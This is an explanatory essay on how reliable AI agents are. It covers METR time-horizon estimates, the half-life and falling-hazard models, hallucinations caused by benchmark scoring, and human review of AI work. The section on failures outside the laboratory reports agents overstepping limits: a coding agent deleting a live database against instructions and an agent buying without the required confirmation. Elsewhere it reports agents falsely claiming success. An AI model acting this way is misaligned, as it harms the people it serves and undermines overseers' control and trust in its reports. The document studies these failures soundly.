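Few firms would accept the 50% success rate behind METR's usual time horizons, so METR also estimates horizons at an 80% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons for the models in their 2025 study.

Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He supposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, just as a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% time horizon would then be the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

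If the failure rate is fixed, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. On its older set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, compared with the 93 minutes that a fixed failure rate would have given.

Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses a more flexible curve:

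Chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and s describes how the failure rate changes. If s is 1, the rate is constant and the formula is Ord's original. If s is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton's estimates of s were below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6. The table applies both versions to Claude Opus 4.5.

| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
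|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (s = 1) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Falling failure rate (s = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's estimate | 27 minutes | None |

For a given 50% horizon, a falling failure rate makes the agent worse at short tasks. The new curve still doesn't explain the 27 minutes, and Ord says the discrepancy puzzles him. It may be partly noise, since METR's 95% confidence interval for the longer horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

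The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons remained wide in 2026. METR's longest published horizons that spring were 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate and 3.1 hours at 80%, a ratio of at least five to one. Three hours is a large improvement on 27 minutes, but an 80% success rate still means failing one in five tasks of that length, which would be far too many for refunds or payroll.

Nobody knows how long a task today's agents can complete 99% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If two tasks in 100 have faulty scoring, even a perfect agent might score 98%. According to Ord, Hamilton found that his own curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but METR's curve gives an estimate twenty times as long for the tasks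 agents can complete 99% of the time.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon. If so, agents should reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length some time after they reach 50%, and the delay depends on the curve. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, or a year and a half if horizons double every three months. With s at 0.6, it is ten doublings behind, or about two and a half years. If horizons double every seven months instead, those ten doublings would take about six years.

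### What a falling curve can hide

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so Hamilton's curve can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours for the agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent completes about 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks were alike, a 71% success rate at one hour would imply only about 6% at eight hours. The average success rate falls more slowly because nearly all the eight-hour successes are on easy tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to fall if you look only at the average, although it is constant within every task.

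METR reports that when GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites work by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría finding that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would have been four times shorter if Ord's original model were right and all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

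Zhao uses such repeated runs and finds evidence that five leading models became more likely to fail as tasks got longer, the opposite of what the simple reading of the curve implies. The evidence is weak so far because one author wrote the paper with a lot of help from AI, no journal has reviewed it, and the result disappears for METR's newer data when Zhao keeps only tasks that people completed while being timed. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of METR's tasks have human times based on an expert's estimate instead. The practical lesson for a firm is to run the agent several times on its own tasks.

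### Falsehoods stated with confidence

Some failures are hard to notice because the agent falsely reports success or invents a fact in the same fluent tone it uses for true statements. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations come from ordinary statistical pressures in training and testing.

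The first cause of error is that models learn by imitating text. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples because spelling follows patterns. But if the training text mentions a stranger's birthday once or never, the model has no pattern to infer it from and can still produce a plausible date.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing earns about 20 points and produces about 80 wrong answers, while saying "I don't know" every time earns no points. Developers who choose models by their scores will therefore tend to choose the ones that guess.

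Benchmarks could discourage guessing by penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues recommend that the main benchmarks state such penalties in their instructions, because adding another hallucination test would do little while other benchmarks still reward guessing.

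An accuracy score doesn't measure how often a model is wrong, because a model can also decline to answer. In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini, another OpenAI model from that year, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

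These rates come from questions chosen to be hard, so they don't apply to everyday use or to the models of late 2026. Some more recent evidence suggests that agents' reported confidence is becoming more accurate. On the airline tasks, the average gap between the confidence agents reported and how often they succeeded was 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5. An 11-point gap is still too large for a retailer to rely on an agent's report that it is 95% sure.

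### Failures outside the laboratory

A customer can hold a firm to the information its software gives. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a grieving passenger because its website chatbot had told him, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The sum is small, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to thousands of customers before anyone complains.

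Agents can also do damage directly. Rabanser and colleagues describe how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions not to, though the user later recovered the data. They also mention OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported further cases of agents acting outside their instructions.

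Rabanser and colleagues think that their tests could have revealed all three weaknesses before release. This is plausible for the chatbot, since asking it the same legal question several times might have produced different answers. However, the right test is easier to name after an accident than before one. We can't tell from these cases how often agents fail, because nobody counts the refunds and bookings that unsupervised agents handle correctly. But the cases do show that a written prohibition isn't enough to stop an agent from doing something it has the access to do.

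### The same work done by people

People are unreliable too. In METR's data, skilled people succeeded on only about half of the tasks about 90 minutes long. But their success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer, and was still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would have reduced it to about 6%.

Hamilton's estimate of s for people is about 0.37, compared with about 0.6 for AI. Suppose a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of four hours. On half-hour tasks, these figures give the agent an 82% success rate and the person 73%. On 32-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 9% of the time and the person 22%. This may be because people are better at recovering from earlier mistakes. But Ord points out that the human curve also mixes people of different ability, which would flatten it even if nobody recovered from mistakes, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

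Firms will often want AI to do the work and a person to check it. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

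A medical trial published the same year found something similar. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. The doctors gained very little from GPT-4 even though, on these written cases, it scored about 16 percentage points higher alone than doctors did without it.

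Reviewers also miss AI errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues trained 44 doctors to use language models critically, then gave them advice from one. One group received correct advice throughout and scored about 85%. The other received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases and scored about 73%. Training people to be critical of AI therefore doesn't make them catch every error. The trial was small and the errors were planted, so it can't show how often doctors would be misled in practice.

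Human review can add more errors than it removes once an agent is accurate enough. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 80 of these but also wrongly changes 5% of the correct ones, which adds 45 errors and brings the total down to 65. If a better agent gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 8 but adds about 50, so the total rises from 10 to about 52.

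A firm may still need a reviewer once its agent becomes very accurate. The 10 remaining errors might include a refund of £50,000, while most of the reviewer's own errors might involve only a few pounds. A rule that sends only large refunds to a person would catch the expensive mistake and give the reviewer far fewer correct decisions to change by mistake. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does without a person, the more reliable it has to be. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but isn't fit to work alone.
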